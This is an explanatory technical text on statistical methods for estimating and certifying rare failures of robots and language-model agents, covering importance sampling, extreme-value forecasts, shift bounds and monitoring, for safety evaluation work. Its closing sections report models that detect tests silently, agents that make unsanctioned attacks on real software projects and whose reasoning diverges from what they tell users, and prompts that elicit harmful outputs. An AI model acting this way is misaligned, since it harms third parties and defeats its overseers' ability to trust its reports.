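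Importance splitting estimates how often by dividing the way to a rare state into levels. In the repair system, a natural level is the number of broken components. The simplest version works like this:

1. Start 1,000 runs with one broken component. Stop each run when a second component breaks or when everything works again.
2. Record the share of runs that reached two broken components, and save the complete state of the system at each of these arrivals.
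3. Start 1,000 new runs from states drawn at random from the saved ones, with fresh random events, and record the share that reach three broken components before everything is repaired.
4. Continue up to nine, then multiply the eight shares.

Suppose each share is about one in ten. The probability of going from one broken component to nine is then $10^{-8}$, and 8,000 runs estimate it with a relative standard error of roughly

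$$\sqrt{8 \times \frac{0.9}{0.1 \times 1000}} \approx 27\%.$$

Direct sampling would need about 1.4 billion runs for the same precision. The formula assumes that the saved states at each level are about equally likely to reach the next level. If only a few of them ever reach it, the real error is much larger.

Splitting requires a system that the analyst can stop, save and restore. Logs aren't enough, since they seldom contain everything that affects what happens next. In a simulator, the saved state has to include the policy's memory as well as the positions of the people. For a language-model agent, it has to include the conversation, the files and the state of every tool the agent has used. The analyst can't restore the system once the agent has emailed a real customer.

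### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, the analyst runs a simulation with altered probabilities that make failures more common, and weights each run by its original probability divided by its altered one. The estimated failure probability is the sum of the failed runs' weights divided by the total number of runs.

For example, suppose that a person steps out from behind a shelf in one warehouse run in 1,000, and that the robot then collides 10% of the time. These collisions contribute 0.0001 to the failure probability. The analyst makes the person step out in half of all runs, so each run in which this happens gets a weight of 0.001/0.5, or 0.002. In 1,000 runs there will be about 50 collisions, and the estimate is 50 × 0.002/1,000, or 0.0001. Its relative standard error is 14%. Direct sampling would need about half a million runs to achieve the same error.

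To compute the weights, the analyst must know the original probabilities and be able to change them. A simulator allows both, though the original probabilities may be guesses about how people behave. For a language model, the analyst needs the probabilities the model assigns to its possible next words. A log of finished runs doesn't give the analyst the original probabilities or a way to change them.

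Suppose now that the floor is wet in another one run in 1,000 and that the robot collides in half of those runs. This adds 0.0005, so the true failure probability is 0.0006. The analyst doesn't know about this danger, and the altered simulation has a wet floor in only one run in 100,000. In 995 out of 1,000 such studies, no wet-floor collision occurs, and the analyst reports 0.0001 with a standard error of 14%. This estimate is precise but only a sixth of the true probability. In the other five studies, one collision with a weight of 100 raises the estimate above 0.1. The average over many studies is still correct, as expected from the theory, even though almost every individual study gives the wrong answer.

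The analyst can't detect this from the reported error, because it is computed from the same runs. Splitting can fail in the same way. If the levels measure how close the robot is to a person, the method makes many copies of runs in which somebody comes near, but few or no copies of runs that lead to a collision in another way, such as a load falling from the robot as it turns.

### Finding a trained policy's failures

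Importance sampling depends on knowing where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2019) learned this from versions of the same policy saved earlier in training, which fail more often and so provide plenty of examples. They trained a second network to predict from the initial conditions whether a run would fail, used it to pick dangerous conditions for testing the final policy, and weighted the results to correct the estimated failure rate for this selection. In simulated driving and humanoid walking, this found failures and estimated their rates orders of magnitude faster than random testing.

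The shortcut relies on the final policy failing in the same kinds of situations as its predecessors. If training removes the old failures and introduces a new one, the predictor will steer the tests away from the new one.

One can also search for failures directly, by optimising a prompt until a language model misbehaves or by fine-tuning the model to do so. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that such a search may find failures so contrived that they never come up in practice, and may miss real ones because it searches over the wrong kind of input or gets stuck. They instead extrapolate from ordinary queries.

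A single harmless answer to a query reveals little, but the probability of a harmful answer to the same query might be one in a hundred or one in a billion. Jones and colleagues call this the query's elicitation probability. For a specific harmful sentence, they can compute it from the model's output probabilities without waiting for the model to produce the sentence. They then ask how high the worst query's elicitation probability will be among many more queries than they tested. For an elicitation probability $p$ they define the score

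$$\psi = -\ln(-\ln p),$$

and let $Q(n)$ be the score that only one query in $n$ exceeds. Extreme value theory, which describes the largest values in big samples, suggests that $Q(n)$ often rises in a straight line with $\ln n$. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set and extend it.

Suppose that one query in 100 has an elicitation probability above $10^{-6}$ and one in 1,000 has one above $10^{-4}$. The exponent shrinks from 6 to 4, a factor of 2/3. On a straight line, it shrinks by the same factor with each further tenfold increase in the number of queries, to 2.67 and then 1.78. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 queries is therefore $10^{-1.78}$, or about one in 60, even though all the answers in the test may have been harmless. If the second measurement had been $10^{-4.5}$, about a third as large, the forecast would have been about one in 340, nearly six times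 lower.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used between 100 and 1,000 queries to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others.

| Worst query, specific harmful outputs | Extreme-value line | Log-normal fit to all queries |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
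| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of 50, but 72% of forecasts were within a factor of ten, so the average comes largely from a minority that missed by much more. The share of underestimates matters most for safety, because a developer who relies on a forecast that is too low may release a model that isn't ready.

In a smaller experiment, they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, and looked for a keyword that indicates useful instructions. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would elicit such an answer more than half the time. They also asked another Claude model multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere, under up to 100,000 different system prompts. The forecast for the worst prompt was off by 0.05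 on average, but by 0.14 when no prompt in the test set had made the model more likely than not to choose the bad option, which is when a forecast is needed.

Even if the worst query is unlikely to elicit a harmful answer, the combined risk across many queries can be high. If 100,000 queries each have an elicitation probability of one in 100,000, the chance of at least one harmful answer is 63%. Forecasts of this combined risk made from 1,000 queries were off by 1.3 powers of ten on average.

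These forecasts cover rarer failures than the zero-failure bound does. A thousand harmless answers would show, at 95% confidence, only that fewer than 0.3% of answers are harmful, which still allows up to 300 in 100,000. But the forecasts come without a confidence level, and they are right only if the line stays straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this for deployments up to about 1,000 times larger than the test set, but real ones can involve billions of queries. They also drew the test and deployment queries from the same source, so they didn't study users who change their behaviour or attackers who adapt to the model. They suggest measuring elicitation probabilities after release too, and updating the forecast as real queries come in.

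## Whether the certificate still holds after deployment

The certificate for data set A applies only if future runs happen under the same conditions as the 1,000 rollouts. A shift is any difference between those conditions and the deployment conditions. The robot may be just as safe after a shift, but the old rollouts alone are no longer enough to show it. The operator may be able to keep some of the evidence, depending on what has changed.

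### Four kinds of shift

| What changes | Rows of the chain that change | Evidence the operator can keep |
|---|---|---|
| The starting situations | None | All transition counts, but not the overall share of failed runs |
| The environment | Those for states where the change has an effect | Counts for the other rows |
| The policy, after retraining or with a new prompt | Possibly all | Records of how the environment responded to each action |
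| Whether the policy takes itself to be tested | Possibly all | Rollouts in which it did not suspect a test |

If one run in ten starts in Near, the fitted chain's estimate rises to 0.0015, as it did after the layout change. A new certificate also needs an upper limit on the failure probability for runs that start in Near. Suppose 167 of the rollouts in data set A passed through Near and one of them ended in a collision. With an error allowance of 2.5% for each limit, the failure probability is at most 0.0056 from Clear and 0.033 from Near, so the certificate's limit rises from 0.0048 to about 0.0083. This assumes that a person who is close at the start poses the same risk as one who comes close during a run.

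When the environment changes, the operator has to judge which rows the change affects, and can't confirm that judgement from the old log. A busier floor makes encounters more frequent but may leave the risk after late braking unchanged. A wet floor lengthens braking distances, so it changes the row for Late and probably the one for Near.

A new policy is harder to deal with, because each row of the fitted chain combines the robot's choices with the warehouse's response to them. If the log also records actions, the operator can estimate the responses separately and recompute the rows with the new policy's action probabilities. This works only for actions that the old policy took often enough. *Deep SPI*, by Delgrange and colleagues, gives an example in which the old policy rarely entered one region, so the learned model wrongly assigns a reward of 20 to some states there. The true reward is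 negative, but a new policy optimised in the model goes directly to those states.

Their method therefore requires each update to keep the ratio of every action's new probability to its old one between $2-C$ and $C$, for some $C$ between 1 and 2. This limit also preserves some safety evidence, because a run with $k$ decisions can become at most $C^k$ times as likely. With 100 decisions per run, the failure probability can rise at most 2.7-fold if $C = 1.01$, but almost 14,000-fold if $C = 1.1$, which would make the old evidence nearly useless. A new prompt may change the action probabilities by more than any such limit allows.

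New versions of language models can be riskier than old ones. In September 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that in simulations OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software supply chains more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Rollouts from those earlier models would have understated its risk.

### How far the failure probability can move

If the operator knows how much each row has changed, a simple bound limits the effect on the failure probability. The total variation distance between the old and new rows of state $i$ is

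$$d_i = \tfrac12 \sum_j |p'_{ij} - p_{ij}|,$$

which is the amount of probability that has moved from some next states to others.

Imagine running the old and new chains side by side, using the same random draws wherever possible. When both are in state $i$, they can take the same next step with probability $1-d_i$, so they separate with probability $d_i$. If they never separate, either both runs fail or neither does. The failure probabilities $F$ and $F'$ can therefore differ by at most the chance that the runs ever separate, which gives

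$$|F' - F| \le \sum_i N_i\, d_i,$$

where $N_i$ is the expected number of visits to state $i$ per run in the old chain. If the start distribution has changed too, its total variation distance has to go into the sum.

Suppose new shelving makes people harder to see, and the probability of moving from Near to Late rises from 0.1 to 0.3. The probability of moving from Near to Clear falls by the same 0.2, so $d_i$ is 0.2 for Near and zero for the other states. A run visits Near 0.2 times on average, so the bound on the change in failure probability is 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. Solving the equations for the new chain gives a failure probability of about 0.003, up from 0.001.

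The bound is 20 times too large because it treats every separation as the difference between a safe run and a collision. The exact change is

$$F' - F = \sum_i N_i \sum_j (p'_{ij} - p_{ij})\, f'_j,$$

where $f'_j$ is the failure probability from state $j$ in the new chain. In the example this is 0.2 × 0.2 × (0.053 − 0.003), or 0.002. An operator who knows the new probabilities should use this formula. The bound is useful when only the size of the changes is known, and it also shows which rows matter most. A change of 0.01 in Clear's row could move the failure probability by 0.012, but the same change in Late's row could move it by only 0.0002.

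The bound does not help with states missing from the log. A loading ramp that no rollout visited has zero expected visits in the old chain, so its row adds nothing to the sum, however dangerous the ramp is. If deployed robots leave Clear for the ramp 5% of the time, Clear's row has changed by at least 0.05 and the bound is at least 0.06, which is equivalent to counting every trip to the ramp as a collision. But the operator learns the 5% figure only from deployment, because the old rollouts contain no trips to the ramp.

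Suppose a company's driverless cars have a good record on city streets and open freeways, and then several of them drive into a construction closure on a freeway. The company could pause freeway rides and keep the cars running on city streets. That would be sensible, because these incidents don't invalidate the record from city streets, while miles on open freeways are weak evidence of how a car behaves at a closure.

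### Predicting the effect of a fix

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* uses similar reasoning to predict how a deliberate change would affect an agent's success rate. Suppose a developer adds a fallback tool that sends failed tool calls back to planning. The estimated effect is the expected number of visits to the changed row times a sum over that row's transitions, where each term is the change in the transition's probability times the chance of success from the state it leads to. This differs from the exact formula only in using the old chain's chances of success instead of the new chain's. For the new shelving, the same method gives 0.0020, almost exactly the true change.

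The paper also gives a worst-case bound, which replaces the visits from the start state with the largest row sum of the whole matrix. This bound is useless in the warehouse, because even if late braking rose only from 0.1 to 0.2 per encounter, the bound would allow the success probability to change by more than 1.

The arithmetic is correct for the edited chain, but applying it to the repaired system is a causal claim. As with the sensor meant to halve late braking, the operator assumes that the fix changes only the row it targets. Rollouts from before the fix can't establish that, or even how much the fix changes that row.

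Suppose slow robots in the log brake late half as often as fast ones, so the operator introduces a speed limit. If the slow robots were mostly in wide aisles, where people are easier to see, the limit may not reduce late braking. The fallback tool may also help less than expected, because an agent that returns to planning still has the failed call in its context and may plan differently from an agent that has just started.

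A randomised trial can test the claim. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in late braking from 10% to 5% of encounters, the operator needs about 430 encounters with the fix and 430 without, or 4,300 runs in total. Detecting the resulting drop in collisions directly would take around 94,000 runs. With the shorter trial, the operator must still assume that the collision risk after late braking hasn't changed.

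### Guarantees for a range of environments

The operator can compute the worst case over a set of transition probabilities without predicting a particular shift. In an interval Markov chain, the ranges must be wide enough to cover plausible shifts as well as sampling error. If each of the three probabilities that lead towards a collision in data set A may double, the worst-case failure probability is 0.0099, about ten times the original. The operator has to choose the factor of two by judgement, because the rollouts don't show how much the probabilities will change after deployment.

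Giving each probability its own range can also combine conditions that never occur together. Suppose a busy day has an encounter probability of 0.3 and a late-braking probability of 0.05, while a quiet day has 0.1 and 0.15. With a collision risk of 0.05 after late braking, the failure probability is about 0.0011 on busy days and 0.0008 on quiet ones. An interval chain would combine the busy day's encounters with the quiet day's late braking and give 0.0032.

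Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs*, avoid this by sampling whole environments, so that related probabilities change together. They studied a drone crossing a valley, with 900 parameters describing the weather, and required a 90% probability of arriving safely. When all wind directions were equally likely, they could guarantee with 99.99% confidence that the drone can meet this requirement on at least 90.6% of days. When wind towards the north was twice as likely as in other directions, the guarantee fell to 77.0% of days. So a guarantee over sampled environments may no longer hold if some environments become more or less common.

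Badings and colleagues also assume that the drone knows the day's weather and can choose a different strategy each day. *Learning Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Markov Decision Processes* (2023) instead presents a method for finding a single policy that works in all the sampled environments and in new ones, but the method needs a complete model of each sampled environment.

Schnitzer, Abate and Parker remove that requirement in *Certifiably Robust Policies for Uncertain Parametric Environments*. They train a policy on one set of environments, then record its runs in a second set. From the runs in each of these environments they compute a lower limit on the policy's performance, and they use the lowest of these limits as the guarantee. They also bound the probability that the policy will perform below this guarantee in a new environment.

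On a drone benchmark with 300 environments in the second set and up to a million runs in each, the policy was certified to reach its goal safely with probability at least 0.710. The lowest true probability among those environments was 0.711. With 99% confidence, at most 2.7% of new environments would fall below the guarantee, and in a check on 1,000 new environments, 0.3% did. The bound would have been 1.5% if the performance in each environment had been known exactly. It is higher because it allows for a few of the lower limits being wrong.

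The number of environments limits this guarantee, no matter how many runs are collected in each. An operator with a million rollouts from each of ten warehouses can say with 95% confidence only that at most 26% of new warehouses will be worse than the worst of the ten. Even this holds only if the ten are a random sample of the places where the robot will work.

### Testing an old model in a new setting

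An operator who can record some runs in the new warehouse before relying on the robot there can use them to check whether the old model still fits. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) start with a model whose transition probabilities have Clopper–Pearson intervals, and use a model checker to bound its failure probability. They then use runs from the new setting to compute, for each state, the posterior probability that its new transition probabilities lie within the old intervals. If they do for every state, the old bound still holds.

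Suppose the operator uses the limits from data set B, which gave a failure probability of at most 0.0067, and records 250 runs in a second warehouse. The robot meets people 50 times and brakes late five times without a collision, exactly the same proportions as before. With uniform priors, the probability that a row is below its old limit is 0.85 for Clear, 0.82 for Near and 0.71 for Late. The probability that all three are below their limits is the product, 0.49. Even with matching proportions, 250 runs aren't enough to be confident that the old limits hold.

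Peper and colleagues summarise the states' scores by their median, because states with few observations would otherwise lower the result. In their tests, which included a simulated car that estimates its position from camera images, the median distinguished the original environment from altered ones. But the median doesn't support the safety bound. In the warehouse it is 0.82, and it would be the same if every late braking in the new warehouse ended in a collision. Even the lowest score, 0.71, is higher than the probability that all rows are within their limits.

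### Monitoring and its delay

Many shifts happen without warning, so the operator has to look for them in deployed runs. A monitor for shifts does this by comparing transitions across many runs with the fitted chain, whereas ProbGuard's monitor checks whether a single run is becoming dangerous.

Suppose the operator wants to know if the probability of a collision after late braking doubles from 0.05 to 0.10. A sequential test starts with a score of 1. Each collision multiplies the score by 0.10/0.05, or 2, and each recovery multiplies it by 0.90/0.95, or about 0.95. The alarm goes off when the score reaches 20. If the probability is still 0.05, the chance of an alarm is at most 5%, however long the test runs.

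If the probability has doubled, the logarithm of the score grows on average by

$$0.1\,\ln 2 + 0.9\,\ln\frac{0.90}{0.95} \approx 0.0207$$

per late braking. It has to reach $\ln 20$, or about 3, which takes about 150 late brakings. At 0.02 per run, these take 7,500 runs, more than five weeks at 200 runs a day. By then there will have been about 15 collisions. Counting collisions per run would take about as long, so the chain gives no advantage here.

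The chain is much better at detecting changes in common transitions. If late braking rises from 10% to 30% of encounters, a similar test needs about 20 encounters, or 100 runs, which take half a day. A test based on collisions would need about 2,300 runs, during which about seven collisions would happen. Monitoring the common steps that lead towards a failure therefore gives earlier warning, though it won't reveal a shift that affects only the last step.

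The simple version of the test works best when the shift comes early, because after months of normal operation the score is close to zero and takes a long time to recover. The usual remedy is to reset the score to 1 whenever it falls below 1. With this reset, false alarms recur, about once a year for late braking in the warehouse.

Another method can detect shifts that the operator hasn't specified in advance. *Detecting sudden and gradual drifts in business processes from execution traces* (2020) compares the most recent runs with those just before them, using a chi-square test of whether the two groups have the same distribution. The detection delay is the number of runs between the change and the end of the later window. Short windows detect a change sooner but contain too few rare events to show a change in their rate. A window of 1,000 warehouse runs has about 20 late brakings, so doubling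 the collision risk would usually mean two collisions instead of one.

An operator can notice some shifts the first time they happen, without using statistics. Examples include a robot entering an unlisted state or a car driving into a closed construction zone.

### When the policy suspects a test

A language model can detect signs that it is being tested and change its behaviour in response. If it detects signs of a test in every logged rollout, the fitted chain describes only its behaviour under that condition. More rollouts of the same kind won't show how it behaves otherwise, and neither will tests of the Markov property, because the log contains no examples of that behaviour.

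The suspicion may not appear in the log either. Anthropic researchers used interpretability tools to examine the internal activity of their model Claude Mythos Preview. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that the model suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing without mentioning it in its reasoning. That figure doesn't show how often the suspicion changed what the model did.

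Suppose an agent completes 1,000 test runs without a failure and suspects a test in 29% of them. The operator doesn't need to know which 710 runs were free of suspicion, because none of the 1,000 failed. Those 710 runs give a 95% upper limit of 0.0042 on the failure rate, compared with 0.0030 for all 1,000. The 0.0042 limit applies to deployment only if the 710 runs resemble deployment in other respects. They may have been easier tasks that gave the agent no reason to suspect a test.

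More realistic tests can reduce the problem. In November 2025 AISI described test software that imitates a coding agent working inside an AI company, and found that it led models to consider the possibility of a test much less often than an existing tool did. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models examined couldn't reliably tell these test runs from real deployment data.

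Even if a judge can't reliably tell test runs from deployment runs, the rates of rare failures in the two can differ greatly. Suppose the best possible judge, shown equal numbers of test and deployment runs, identifies 55% correctly. The total variation distance between the two kinds of run is then 0.1, so their failure probabilities could differ by up to 0.1. Guaranteeing a difference of at most 0.001 would require showing that the best possible judge is right no more than 50.05% of the time, which would take millions of runs.

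Believing that a situation isn't real could also make an agent less careful, in which case tests would overstate its risk. Anthropic has described four incidents in cybersecurity tests where Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet.

A more serious case occurred in AISI's own tests in July 2026. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents had open internet access and that some safety filters were off, so the tests didn't reproduce the conditions of ordinary use. The agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet 19 times in 122 attempts at two challenges, according to AISI's technical paper, which the programmer Simon Willison quotes. In the most serious instance, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The agent reasoned that the code-sharing site GitHub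 was probably real, but apparently still thought the project's developers were part of the test, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, AISI's October 2026 follow-up, examines why Mythos 5 pursued the attack and draws wider lessons about oversight. In the technical paper that Willison quotes, AISI was uncertain how far the model recognised that it was acting against real people, so the incident alone can't show whether Mythos 5 would attack people it knew to be real.

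A newer model might attack less often in the same test because it behaves better, because it is more suspicious that it is being tested, or both. Its attack rate in the test therefore can't simply be used as an estimate of its rate in deployment. Comparing runs where the model is suspicious with runs where it isn't would help only if an outside factor, such as a randomly chosen change to the scenario, determined which runs made it suspicious.

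Rollouts from deployment avoid the artificial setting, but the operator still has to recognise failures in them. In April 2026 AISI examined cases in which models continued sabotage after earlier reasoning about it. Mythos Preview's reasoning didn't match what it told users in 65% of its cases, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. If the operator's abstraction relies on the agent's account of its work, such runs will count as successes in the fitted chain.
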